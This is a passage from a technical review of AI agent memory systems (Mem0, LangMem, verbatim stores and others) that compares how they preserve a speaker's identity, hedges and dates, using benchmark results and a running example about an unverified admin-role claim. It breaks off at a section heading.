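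Wikidata has no good way to store Carl's report. A reference is a flat list of properties and values attached to a claim, and it can identify where an editor found the claim but not the series of people who passed it on. *Knowledge Graph Re-engineering Along the Ontological Continuum* (2026), a comparison of large public databases, lists six kinds of provenance for Wikidata, including authorship and type of evidence. It lists a chain of aggregation for some other databases but not for Wikidata.

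A flat record causes problems whichever source the agent names. If the agent names Carl, then when Dana corrects herself, a search for everything that came from her will miss the entry. If it names Dana, it attributes words to her that it never heard her say. If it names both, a single report will look like two separate ones.

Partridge, Mitchell and Cola (2025), in *Digitalizing Uncertain Information*, argue that an information system should be able to "store testimony as testimony down a testimony chain". They are designing a format for intelligence services, which can't wait until a claim is certain to store it. In their example, an informant called Bindi says that Anne could have been in Edinburgh on 30 March 2024. The system represents its own beliefs as the set of possible situations consistent with them, and it keeps a separate set for Bindi's beliefs at the time she spoke. It can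 then record that Anne was in Edinburgh in all of Bindi's situations while leaving open whether she was actually there. It repeats this pattern for each speaker in a longer chain.

Partridge and colleagues had not yet tested the format in a working system, and their example shows two weaknesses. Bindi said that Anne *could have been* in Edinburgh, but the stored version records her as believing that Anne *was* there. The format has a category for possible but uncertain claims, so a more careful entry could have kept the hedge. The format also records what Bindi believed, which the system can only infer from what she said. If she was lying, the entry is false even though the system processed her words correctly, so it is safer to record what she said.

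Databases can already nest reports in simpler ways. Vitali and Pasqual describe a recent version of RDF, the web standard for triples, that lets one triple appear inside another. A program can therefore store "Carl said (Dana said (Alice is an admin))" and still search for Dana.

Vitali and Pasqual also propose an alternative to ranks for deciding which reports become facts. In their system, the verb that links a person to a claim has a type:

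- With a verbatim verb, such as "said" in Dana's case, the system stores the claim and draws no conclusions from it.
- With a belief verb, it draws conclusions but keeps them separate from the facts.
- With a knowledge verb, it adds the claim to the facts.

This makes the rule explicit, but whoever chooses the verb can determine what the agent treats as fact. If a language model rewrote Dana's remark as "Dana knows that Alice is an admin", the agent would treat it as a fact that Alice is an admin.

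Extraction adds a link to every chain, even one that starts with Dana speaking directly to the agent. *Comparability in the public olfactory record* (2026), a paper on a dataset about smells, treats each value that its software extracted from a text as "a claim by us about what a source says". Each value comes with the name of the extraction software, a date, a label for how far anyone has verified it and the original sentence, so a reader can check the value against that sentence. An agent that did the same would store Dana's sentence next to the model's version of it.

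The original sentence also preserves the name the speaker used. Wikidata's statements are about numbered items, and *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) describes optional qualifiers that record what the source called an item. Dana said only "Alice". If the extraction step replaced the name with an employee number, the entry would hide the ambiguity that led to her mistake, and anyone who checked it later would think she had identified a particular person.

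## Mem0 and LangMem: hearsay stored as fact

Mem0, from the company of the same name, and LangMem, from LangChain, are memory packages for agents. In both, a language model determines how each entry is worded and whether it gives a source, as editors do in Wikidata. The entries are mostly short facts with no named speaker, so both packages come close to a memory made entirely of belief entries.

### Mem0 stopped overwriting in April 2026

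*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) presented the original design, which extracts facts from a conversation, consolidates them and retrieves them later. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that this design used two calls to a language model. The first listed candidate facts, and the second compared them with existing entries and decided whether to add, update or delete. If someone told the agent on 12 June that Alice was no longer an admin, the second call could replace "Alice is an admin" with "Alice is not an admin", regardless of who said it. The company now says that these overwrites sometimes erased key information.

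Version 2.0.0, which Mem0's *SDK & Tools* dates to 14 April 2026, dropped the second call. A review of the source code from May 2026, also titled *Mem0*, describes the new procedure:

1. The program finds existing entries related to the new messages.
2. It gives a language model those entries, the recent conversation and the date.
3. The model writes new facts, turns phrases like "last Friday" into dates and links the facts to related older entries.
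4. The program skips exact duplicates and stores the rest.

The new version of Mem0 never changes or deletes an older entry automatically. According to Mem0's *Platform*, if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the memory keeps both cities, and the search ranks the current one higher. In Mem0's own tests, this raised the score on questions about updated facts from 79.5 to 93.6 out of 100. With conversations of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the new version scored only 35.7 on questions that required resolving a contradiction, its lowest result in ten categories. The memory now keeps both sides of a contradiction, but it keeps them as bare claims, which give the agent no reason to prefer either.

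Mem0 also began to give equal weight to the agent's own statements, which the old version often ignored. This helps the agent remember, for example, that it has booked a flight. But if the agent tells somebody on 12 May that Alice's admin status is confirmed, Dana's guess can enter the memory again as a separate fact. Since late June 2026, a search of Mem0's memory has also returned a field called "attributed_to". It appears to separate the user's statements from the agent's, so it wouldn't identify Dana if Carl had passed on her remark. The code review found that the default records weren't enough to reconstruct the exact message behind an entry.

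Developers can still update or delete entries themselves. But if someone deletes the entry saying that Alice lost her role, the search may return the older entry saying that she is an admin. In May, Mem0 added an option to delete the older entries along with the new one, but it is off by default.

LangMem works more like the old Mem0. According to LangChain's reference pages, by default it can add entries and update those that new information has contradicted or made outdated, but it can't delete any. LangChain's *Background Quickstart Guide* says the agent can save notes itself during a conversation or leave the extraction to a background process. LangChain warns that some models add too many entries and others update too many. A model that updates too many might replace the staff directory's listing with whatever Mira said last.

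### What happens to the speaker and the hedge

*Manufactured Confidence*, a June 2026 paper by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, tests both products on the kind of claim that Dana made. In the test, Alice is a viewer, the lowest of four access levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner), but a user writes that Alice has become an admin. Kwon sent this message to Mem0, LangMem and a control that stores every message verbatim with its speaker.

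Both products stored the claim without attribution every time, and the control never did. In one test, a user complained about a broken coffee machine and then mentioned that Alice had "made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." The date suggests Kwon tested the new version of Mem0, which keeps old entries but still rewrites each new remark.

This result is good evidence that the products leave out who made a claim, but it doesn't measure how often they leave out expressions of doubt. Kwon describes it as a 100% rate of turning hedged remarks into confident facts, but the five messages are casual, and none contains a hedge such as "probably" or "I heard". Kwon also counted an entry as a failure if it stated the claim without a word of attribution, such as "said" or "user:". The control was bound to pass because it puts "user:" in front of every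 message.

Two smaller tests give better evidence about how these systems handle doubt. The first used Zep, a product that stores facts as a graph. When told that someone was "probably" an admin, Zep did not store this as a flat fact in any of 12 cases. When told "rumor has it" that someone had become one, it stored the promotion as a fact in 11 of 12. In the second test, Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gave Mem0 ten remarks containing hedges or hearsay. Mem0 stored nothing for two of them, and an automatic checker flagged five of the other eight entries for losing the hedge or the sign of hearsay. The checker also wrongly flagged one of five entries made from confident statements, so the count is approximate. One of the flagged entries came from a rumour that Alice had admin access after a reorganization. Mem0 stored the promotion as a fact and dated it to "around late July or early August 2026",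 although the rumour gave no date.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that memory systems can also lose the conditions attached to a fact. It tested four systems, including Mem0, on short essays with conditional facts, such as that a man draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. One question was whether he would draw one after meditating. When an essay spread the rule over several sentences, all four systems tended to lose important details. In one case, a man built clockwork figures only when his motivation was at least 8 out of 10, and the memory kept the figures and a motivation chart but not the threshold. Stronger models inside the memory systems generally didn't help. A verbatim store did best on these conditional questions and worst on questions that required combining scattered facts. *MemFail* describes Mem0's older method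 of updating entries, so its results may not apply to the current version. A lost condition would matter in the admin case too, if Dana had said that Alice was an admin only until the end of a project.

### Flat claims, hedged claims and named sources

Kwon then left out the memory products and put different versions of the claim directly into an agent's prompt. The agent had to grant a request for access, deny it or pass it to a person. The table gives the share of 72 requests that the agent wrongly granted.

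| Claim in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, with "a user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, citing the "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| She is "probably" an admin | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
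| "Rumor has it" that she is | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "A user thinks" that she is | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recorded as admin "but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The repeated 0.81 is a product of the mix of requests. Any model that treats Alice as an admin gets that score, because it grants everything an admin may have and refuses only what requires an owner. The models therefore accepted the flat claim completely, and adding "a user states" made a clear difference only to Haiku. (GPT-4o mini also became more careful about attributed claims in a repeat that allowed some randomness in its answers.)

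Kwon concludes that the models respond to confidence and ignore the source. The "system of record" row supports this only weakly, since an agent has good reason to believe a company's official records and can't tell from the sentence that the citation is false. Most of the models trusted an unnamed user just as much, which is more worrying.

The models didn't seem biased toward granting access. When Alice really was an admin but the prompt said flatly that she was a viewer, all three models in that test refused every legitimate request. Hedging the false claim stopped this in Sonnet and Llama, but not in GPT-4o mini.

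The "a user thinks" row is weaker support for storing Dana's exact words than it looks, because the phrase helped much less in a second task. In that task, the agent approved expenses and the prompt overstated the remaining budget. When the prompt stated the figure without qualification, every model gave wrong approvals in 38% of cases. With "a user thinks", the rate stayed at 38% for GPT-4o mini and Llama, and fell to 33% for Haiku and 15% for Sonnet and Qwen. Only saying that nobody had reconciled the figure worked well for all five models.

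Hearsay wording was also an unreliable safeguard in the access task. With "reportedly", four models granted as many requests as they did for a flat claim, and Llama granted slightly fewer. Their explanations suggest different reasons. GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt in the 19 grants Kwon examined for each, while Sonnet mentioned the lack of verification in 18 of its 19 and granted access anyway. The newer GPT-5.4 did much better, with an average wrong-grant rate of 0.05 across three hearsay phrases, but GPT-5.4 mini's rate was still 0.41. These models are no longer the newest, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

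These results seem at first to undermine the case for storing testimony records. Extraction removes the speaker's name, but restoring it hardly changes what the agent does. Zhan and colleagues likewise found that naming the source reduced forbidden actions only modestly.

But the agent can also use the name on 20 May, when it has to find every entry that came from Dana. An ordinary program can do this by searching a field, whether or not the model uses the name. Kwon's experiment covers only how a sentence in the prompt affects a model's output. The result is a reason to have the program use the source before writing the prompt, for example by adding a permission label, as Zhan and colleagues did, or by wording Dana's claim more cautiously than the directory's.

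### A role that used to be correct

Kwon next tested a statement that was true when made but later became outdated. In each conversation Kwon wrote, somebody mentions early on that Alice is an admin, and the discussion moves to other matters. By the time she asks for access, she is only a viewer. When the conversation also mentioned the change, both products stored it, and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products still had Alice stored as an admin, and Sonnet wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (0.69) with Mem0 and 12 (0.75) with LangMem.

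No memory can record a change that the agent never hears about, so a verbatim store would also have contained only the old remark. Kwon didn't include a verbatim store in this test, so the results don't show how much of the harm extraction caused. A record of the remark would at least stay true and show how old the evidence is. Mem0's entry had an approximate date for the promotion, which the agent could have used as a reason to check. LangMem stored that Alice was promoted "last week", which becomes more misleading as the entry ages.

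### Tags, blanket distrust and a second source

An obvious precaution is to tag every remembered claim as unverified. When Kwon did this to entries from Mem0, the share of wrongly granted requests fell from 0.72 to between 0.28 and 0.52, depending on the model. In a version of the test without a memory product, the tag had no effect for GPT-4o mini or Qwen. The tag also led Haiku to pass 74% of requests to a person unnecessarily when the memory was right.

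The words "never verified" had worked almost perfectly in the table above, where they were part of the claim. Kwon's explanation is that a model can easily ignore a tag next to a confident sentence. The claim itself should therefore sound tentative.

Storing the user's exact words didn't reliably prevent wrong grants either. With the verbatim store and no tag, Sonnet made none, but the other four models granted as many requests as they did with Mem0. Sonnet treated the message as a casual remark, while the others apparently treated it as a plain statement of fact.

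Kwon also told the agent that its memory was unreliable and that it must pass on any request that depended on that memory. This prevented every wrong grant, but only because the agent stopped making decisions. All five models passed on every request even when the memory was correct.

Checking the memory against a second source worked. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer and told them to check the memory against it. They got all 30 decisions right without passing any to a person. The directory was always correct in this test, so the models could have ignored the memory altogether. In practice, a directory can be out of date, and there is no directory for most of what people tell an agent. In those cases, Dana's remark is still useful as a reason to ask somebody who would know.

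Kwon also got better results by telling the extracting model to keep hedges, attributions and signs of age. On hedged hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent passed on 70% of requests, up from 35%. Confident statements from good sources stayed confident, and the agent acted on them as before. According to Mem0's *Custom Instructions*, developers can already supply their own extraction prompt, so they could try this without building a new memory system. The change offers no protection from a liar, who can write that the IT department has verified Alice's role.

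### Comparing each entry with the conversation

FACTWASH, the program used to check Mem0, looks for this damage when the memory system writes an entry. It compares the entry with the original text and flags any denial, condition, hedge, attribution or date that the entry leaves out. Two further checks cover calculations. Because the program relies on word lists, it takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

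Kwon tested four of the lists on sentences that other researchers had already annotated, in medical papers, encyclopedia articles and news reports:

| What the list looks for | Share of its finds that were right | Share of real cases it found |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 89% | 94% |
| Conditions | 61% | 67% |
| Hedges | 89% | 66% |
| Attributions | 91% | 49% |

A list can cover most of the common ways to say "not" in English because there are few of them, but people can express doubt or name a source in any number of ways, such as "my sense is" or "I overheard". Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions, then added 40 terms to catch them, which raised the share found from 25% to 92%. On a new set in the same style, the longer list found 14%. After three more rounds of additions, it found 29%.

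A language model recognizes more of these phrases, but it can miss misleading entries when asked to judge the whole entry. Kwon asked models whether each of 44 real memory entries would mislead a later reader. A person had marked 20 of them as misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30% of those and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50%, while the word lists caught 95% with more false alarms. The models' explanations often treated keeping the "core fact" as enough, even though the entry had lost the doubt. A differently worded question might get better answers.

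Both methods miss some changes. If the source says that Alice can access the test server and the entry says that she has server access, the entry has lost the qualifier "test" and overstates her permission. Flagging every lost qualifier would catch this error, but it would also flag 86 of 89 entries that were fine.

How often the failure happens depends on the source of the conversation. Of 20 faulty entries Kwon examined from conversations containing hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost a hedge, an attribution, a denial or a limit on the claim. Only two of 29 faulty entries from business emails (7%) had this fault. *Explicit, Not Longer*, a later paper by Kwon, misreports these percentages as shares of all entries written, rather than of faulty entries. The conversations were written to contain hearsay, so the share is probably lower in ordinary talk. Kwon was the only person to label the emails,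 and chose the same label in only 70% of cases on a second reading.

The other 27 faulty email entries contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. In one email, someone asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report. The memory recorded that Lynn works with Steve in logistics. Keeping hedges would not have prevented this mistake, because the email contained none. Only comparing the entry with the original email would reveal it.

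### Putting doubt in a labelled field

*Explicit, Not Longer* (August 2026) tries to prevent the loss by changing the format. Each note has separate lines for the claim, the source, how certain the claim is and when it held. For Dana's remark they might be:

- Claim: Alice was promoted to admin.
- Source: Dana.
- Certainty: hedged.
- As of: 3 May.

Kwon tested whether a claim's source and certainty would survive when a model had to shorten its notes. The test used 60 claims, on subjects from office projects to medicine. Each was written in two forms with the same content, one with the source and certainty in labelled fields and the other with them in brackets after the claim. A model received one such claim among eight notes and had to reduce the whole set to 25 or 12 words. Another model read only the shortened text and judged whether it presented the claim as qualified, stated it as fact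 or left it out.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt survived, labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Doubt survived, brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims for which fields did better | 37 | 30 |
| Claims for which brackets did better | 2 | 8 |

The fields improved results by about 15 percentage points on both models. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction and repeated the test on Haiku. The result was 28.6% against 13.1%. A lucky choice of claims is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, but Kwon wrote both sets.

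Many of the failures left the claim out entirely, which is less dangerous than storing a rumour as fact. With the 25-word limit, Haiku omitted the claim about half the time with both fields and brackets. It stored the claim as plain fact in 11% of cases with fields and 28% with brackets.

To find out why the fields helped, Kwon tried four other formats. Adding labels improved the results by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Padding the note with irrelevant words didn't help. Writing the source and certainty as full sentences, such as "This came from Dana", added 12.5 points on Haiku and almost nothing on Sonnet. Overall, Kwon couldn't detect a difference between full sentences and the fields. The fields have a practical advantage, since a program can check whether someone has filled them in.

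The gain depends on how tightly the memory's size is limited. At looser limits, which Kwon tested only on an earlier set of ten claims, the effect was small. Kwon, rather than an independent rater, checked 50 results by hand and agreed with the judging model on 86% of them.

The format worked worst when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, but the account plan listed Berlin. The template has only one line for the source, so both had to go on it, and the model that shortened the notes had to separate them. On the seven such claims, the fields had a small advantage on Haiku and almost none on Sonnet. Kwon suggests allowing more than one source per claim but didn't test it. Another solution is to give each report its own entry, so that Dana's remark and Mira's denial each have one speaker, one date and one level of certainty.

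The experiment also doesn't test how the agent acts on what it has stored. A line reading "Certainty: hedged" under a claim stated as fact looks much like the "unverified" tag that several models ignored. A memory system could store the four lines as fields and use a simple program to turn them into a tentative sentence for the model, such as "On 3 May Dana thought that Alice had been promoted." Neither paper tests this combination.

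### Languages that make speakers say how they know

Kwon compares the labelled fields with a feature of grammar called evidentiality, citing the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald. In many languages, speakers must indicate how they know what they state, for instance whether they saw it, worked it out or heard it from someone. In English, phrases such as "I saw" and "apparently" are optional, so a model can easily drop them when it shortens a text. If English required a verb ending for each kind of evidence, an extraction model couldn't write a grammatical sentence about Alice's promotion without choosing one.

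A required field does the same for a memory entry. Software can enforce it by restricting the model's output so that the model cannot write an entry without a source line. In a small pilot, the model filled in all four lines in each of ten records and labelled eight of the claims as rumours or hedged.

Neither grammar nor a template can guarantee the right choice. A speaker can use the eyewitness form for something she only heard about, and a model can write "asserted" next to a rumour. Kwon's checker catches the model's error if it recognizes a hedge in the original text, so incomplete word lists are a problem here too.

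Dana's "I think" expresses how sure she is, whereas an evidential ending would show whether she read the announcement, heard about it at lunch or guessed from Alice's new desk. Those are very different grounds for opening a customer database. Dana never said which applies, so the extraction model can't record it, but it could leave a field for her evidence blank, and the agent could then ask her how she knows.

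## Keeping the whole conversation instead of extracted facts

Mem0 and LangMem lose speakers and hedges because a language model rewrites each remark before storing it. A verbatim store instead cuts the conversation into pieces, saves them unchanged and searches them when a question comes up, so "I think Alice was promoted to admin" stays exactly as Dana typed it. The usual argument for extraction is that short facts are easier to search than long conversations. Tao An tested this in *Fidelity Before Structure* by building one memory system and changing only what it stored.

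### Two stores in one system

An's verbatim store is built without a language model. It holds overlapping pieces of the conversation, each up to 512 characters long, with markers for the turn and the session date. For the other store, GPT-4o-mini processes 40 turns at a time and writes short entries of eight types, such as decisions, events and relationships. Each entry includes a quotation from the original message and identifies whether the user or the assistant wrote it, so these entries have more provenance than Mem0's bare claims.

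The rest of the system is the same for both stores:

1. A search by meaning and keywords picks 30 entries.
2. A second model ranks them and keeps the best 15.
3. GPT-4o answers the question from those 15.
4. GPT-4o-mini compares the answer with the answer key and marks it right or wrong.

The questions come from two benchmarks. One, LoCoMo, contains ten long conversations between pairs of invented people. Language models wrote the dialogue from a persona and a timeline of life events for each speaker, and human annotators then corrected it (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*). Each conversation has about 300 turns over up to 35 sessions. An's main test uses 699 questions that require combining several remarks, working out a date or adding some general knowledge.

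The second benchmark, *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. The user reveals the important facts in passing, for instance by asking about car insurance instead of announcing that they have bought a car. Wu and colleagues hide these sessions among unrelated ones. An used the shorter version, LongMemEval-S, in which each question has its own history of about 115,000 tokens.

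| What the system stored | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Extracted facts | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| Both | 42.5% | 64.6% |

GPT-4o scored 59.9% on LoCoMo with the entire conversation in the prompt and no search, so neither store was worth having for conversations this short. On LongMemEval-S, by contrast, GPT-4o scored 60.6% when it read the full history in an earlier test by Wu and colleagues. That is below An's result for verbatim search, although the two studies used different models to grade the answers.

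### Checking for other explanations

The extracted entries are shorter, so 15 of them give the answering model less to read. The verbatim pieces overlap, which might give the search extra chances to match the right words. An changed these and other features one at a time and reran the LoCoMo questions.

| Change | Verbatim text | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| Up to 60 extracted entries instead of 15 | 43.9% | 29.2% |
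| No overlap between verbatim pieces | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Search by meaning only | 41.8% | 27.5% |
| Extraction from a whole session at a time | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude models as extractor and answerer | 53.9% | 33.2% |

Adding a graph of links between related pieces left the verbatim score about the same, at 43.1%. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o as the extractor also made little difference, moving the extracted store's score from 29.7% to 30.3% on three of the conversations. In An's test on a wider set of 1,540 LoCoMo questions, the official Mem0 package scored 54.7%, compared with 69.9% for verbatim text.

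Part of the gap arises because a 512-character piece includes the remarks around the relevant one, and a short entry doesn't. To measure this effect, An cut the verbatim text into pieces of a sentence or so and gave the model the same total amount to read. The score fell by 6.6 points, compared with the 16.3-point lead that verbatim text had over extraction in that set of runs. Most of the remaining difference seems to come from what extraction leaves out.

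The size of the advantage depends on the rest of the system. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) also compared raw LoCoMo text with extracted facts, using GPT-5-mini. Raw text scored 4 to 10 points higher, while the choice of search method changed average accuracy by 20 points. A team with a poor search method would therefore gain more from improving it than from changing what it stores.

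### What the extracted entries had lost

One paper opens with an instruction from early in a long programming chat, "Please use type hints everywhere." (Type hints are notes in a program that specify what kind of data each part handles.) A memory system that summarised the chat later recorded that the user preferred a consistent code style with type hints. The summary left out "everywhere", so an agent relying on it might add hints to one file and stop.

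The extracted entry kept "everywhere" because it included the quotation. Extraction did well when An planted a fact as one clear sentence. On 50 such conversations, it returned the exact wording 93% of the time, compared with 91% for verbatim text and 14% for summaries. On LoCoMo, extraction failed mostly on facts it had never recorded.

One analysis examined 58 questions that the verbatim store got right and the extracted store got wrong. Each answer appeared in a single message. For 17 of the questions, no extracted entry contained the answer. For another 23, the answer appeared only in raw text that the extractor had copied for context. One of these answers was that a speaker called Caroline is single, which the extractor hadn't recorded as a fact. In the remaining 18 cases, the fact was in the extracted store but the system failed to find or use it. The extractor also tended to miss feelings,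 casual references to time and statements about what somebody did *not* want.

To test the explanation, An deleted random tokens from the verbatim pieces. Accuracy fell at every step, from 43.9% with all the text to 9.0% with a fifth of it. Random deletion imitates extraction only roughly, because it also garbles sentences. A closer imitation used a program designed to compress text by dropping its less important words. Keeping half the text lowered the score from 47.4% to 36.9%.

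Dates had an especially large effect. When a speaker says "yesterday" in a session dated 8 May 2023, the reader needs both the word and the session date to work out which day is meant. On questions about time, An's verbatim store scored 50.2% and the extracted facts 31.2%. Two simpler systems that searched raw text without session dates scored 14.0% and 16.5%. Their search was different too, so the missing dates may not explain the whole difference, but exact wording clearly isn't enough by itself. A record of Dana's remark therefore needs its date as well as her "I think".

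A model can also stay closer to the original wording when it rewrites messages. An had GPT-4o-mini split every message into short statements that kept nearly all the original words, replaced pronouns with names and noted the source turn. These statements are close to testimony records. They scored 36.5%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary extracted facts and 47.4% for verbatim text in the same set of runs. The careful rewriting recovered only about a third of the score lost by extracting facts, which is a reason to keep the original message alongside any rewritten version.

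### Where extracted facts did better

In one test, An planted facts that each fitted a single type of entry, then asked questions that combined two or three of them, such as why the speakers had made a decision. The system passed 81.0% of these questions with extracted facts and 25.0% with verbatim text. A simpler search over verbatim text passed 55.5%. Extraction evidently works when the designer knows in advance what the facts will look like. That might be true of a company's staff roles, since each has a person, a role and a start date, but most of what people say to an agent has no set form.

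The result didn't hold on LoCoMo, where verbatim text also scored higher on questions that combine several remarks. On LongMemEval the evidence conflicts. Wu and colleagues found that replacing the original text with extracted facts lowered accuracy overall but raised it on questions that draw on several sessions, while An found that verbatim text scored 28 points higher on such questions. Wu and colleagues used histories more than ten times as long as An's and extracted facts from smaller pieces of text, and either difference could explain the conflict.

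The system was also less likely to decline unanswerable questions when it used verbatim text. LoCoMo has 446 questions that the conversation doesn't answer, and the system declined 6.5% of them with verbatim text and 15.0% with extracted facts. Raw text nearly always contains something on the topic, and GPT-4o usually presented it as the answer. The extracted store contained less text that could be misused this way. An tried three repairs, and each reduced the number of correct answers on other questions. For example, having GPT-4o-mini first judge whether the text contained an answer raised refusals from 10.8% to 59.4%, but accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 44.6% to 25.6%.

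This weakness matters more for an agent that controls access to a database than you would expect from the overall scores. If nothing in memory settles whether Alice is an admin, the agent should ask somebody, but it is more likely to guess when it has a transcript full of remarks about her.

Verbatim text cost 65% more per question than extracted facts, mainly because the prompts and answers were longer. But more of its answers were right, so the cost per thousand correct answers was about the same, $12.50 for verbatim text and $11.90 for extracted facts. An spent 13 cents extracting facts from all ten LoCoMo conversations and saved $1.64 on answering the 699 questions, so extraction paid for itself after about 55 questions. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini answering, that would have taken about 1,000 questions.

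Storing both verbatim text and extracted facts avoided most of the loss. The combined store scored slightly below verbatim text alone on both benchmarks, but the differences could be due to chance. It kept less than half of the extracted store's advantage in declining to answer.

### Searching by fact and reading the original

The combined store puts facts and raw text in the same search results, but another design uses the facts only for searching. *Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compared the two forms on LoCoMo by checking how often the top five results led to a part of the conversation that answered the question. Extracted facts did this more often than pieces of raw dialogue. A search for "career" in the raw text brought up many sentences that merely mentioned a job. However, the measure counts every turn linked to an entry, so facts linked to long stretches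 of conversation would score well even if they didn't pinpoint the answer.

They then searched the whole store for the important words from each reference answer. The extracted facts were missing 14.5% more of these words than the original dialogue. This figure is only a rough guide, because the search counts a paraphrase as a loss and counts a word as kept even if it appears in an unrelated fact.

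Similarly, in An's data, entries from the extracted store contained 71.8% of the answers' keywords, compared with 59.0% for pieces of verbatim text, but led to far fewer correct answers. A set of entries can contain all of an answer's keywords even if no single entry states the answer.

Sun and colleagues' system, TriMem, searches the facts, follows a stored link to the original dialogue, and gives the model both, along with a profile of each person. Without the original dialogue, TriMem's average score for word overlap with the reference answers fell by 5 to 13 points, depending on the model. In 2024, Wu and colleagues had also added extracted facts to the search index but given the model the original text, and accuracy rose by 5.4% on average.

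In these designs, the entry "Alice is an admin" can be useful even if it is badly worded or wrong, because it helps the search find Dana's message, which the agent then reads. The agent doesn't use the entry as a premise, so it no longer functions as a belief.

### Recall is a different test from truth

LoCoMo and LongMemEval test whether a system can recall what somebody said. Suppose a benchmark included Dana's remark and a question about Alice's role. A system would get full marks for answering "admin", even though Dana had the wrong Alice. A memory that keeps every word has an obvious advantage on such a test. An's results are strong evidence that records preserve more of the conversation, but they don't show that an agent with records ends up with truer beliefs.

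The benchmarks contain few disagreements of any kind. Wu and colleagues chose their filler sessions to avoid contradicting the important ones. LongMemEval has questions about facts that changed, such as a user's new address, but the user is the only source and the latest statement is right. Verbatim text led by 8 points on these 72 questions, though the difference could be due to chance. The scoring rules also accept an answer that gives the old information along with the new.

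An audit by the company penfieldlabs, *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), found 24 questions in the benchmark that attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. A memory that accurately recorded who said what would lose marks on them.

Another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, includes questions about conflicting statements and treats the newest statement as correct. If a later sentence says that the capital of India is Grosseto, a town in Italy, that answer replaces New Delhi. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) identifies 67 questions whose official answer follows the overwritten statement. Two models that read the full text scored 10% and 12% on those questions, against 85% and 83% on questions whose official answer follows the rule. A high score on this set mostly reflects accepting the newest statement, the same bias that critics found in belief revision theory.

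Newer benchmarks come closer to Dana's case. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) gives a system five sources that disagree about a person. Each source tends to be wrong in a particular direction, which the system can learn, and the system may decline to answer. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) has 541 conflicts that no fixed rule can resolve. In 227 of them, sources such as the user's own account and an official record contradict each other. We would learn more about the quality of an agent's beliefs by comparing verbatim and extracted memories on conflicts like these than by running LoCoMo again.

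Most benchmark questions also ask for the missing fact directly, whereas Alice's request on 10 June doesn't mention Dana or the promotion. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tests whether a model acts consistently with earlier information that nobody asks about. Performance on these cases fell sharply as the conversation got longer, while recall of specific facts fell much less.

### Settling the same conflict at every reading

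An agent that keeps only transcripts has no stored answer to whether Alice is an admin. On 10 June it has to find Dana's remark, her correction of 20 May and any email from the personnel office, then work out the answer from them. If Alice asks for something else on 11 June, it has to do all this again.

Finding everything relevant is hard because a later remark can make an earlier one outdated without mentioning it. *STALE* (2026) builds test cases in which the new statement neither denies the old one nor names the attribute that changed. For example, Mira might say that Alice is enjoying her first week in sales. A search for Alice's admin rights could easily return Dana's message and miss Mira's, so the agent would see no conflict to settle.

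The model may draw the wrong conclusion even when every relevant entry is in the prompt, as models did in Wang and colleagues' software-publishing experiment and in Kwon's access tests. An's scores don't measure this problem, because a model can repeat Dana's sentence correctly without judging whether she was right.

*Memanto* (2026) describes a memory system that settles conflicts when it stores new information. If the stored project deadline is 15 April and somebody then says it is 1 May, the system alerts the agent before storing the second date. The agent can replace the old entry, keep it, or store both with a flag for a person to review. This makes later reads quick and consistent. But the agent has to decide with the evidence it has at the time, and if it replaces the old entry, it can't easily reconsider when it learns that the second speaker was mistaken. The system also has to detect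 the contradiction first, so it could miss Mira's remark about the sales team.

Waiting does save the agent from spending effort on claims nobody asks about. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) describes LazyMem, a system that retrieves a broad set of raw text for each question and has a trained model condense the relevant parts. This shortens the prompt, but the agent has to repeat the work for the next question. It could instead save its conclusion about Alice's role as a derived belief the first time somebody needs it, and reconsider it only if a new report about Alice came in.

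## Zep, Eywa, Hindsight and MEMIR: keeping evidence and conclusions side by side

An agent that saves its conclusions needs to be able to trace each one to the messages behind it, or it will again be storing claims without their sources. Four systems from 2025 and 2026 try to keep evidence and conclusions separate but linked. The descriptions of Zep, Eywa and Hindsight come from their developers, while MEMIR comes mainly from university researchers in China and Hong Kong.

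### Zep's penicillin example

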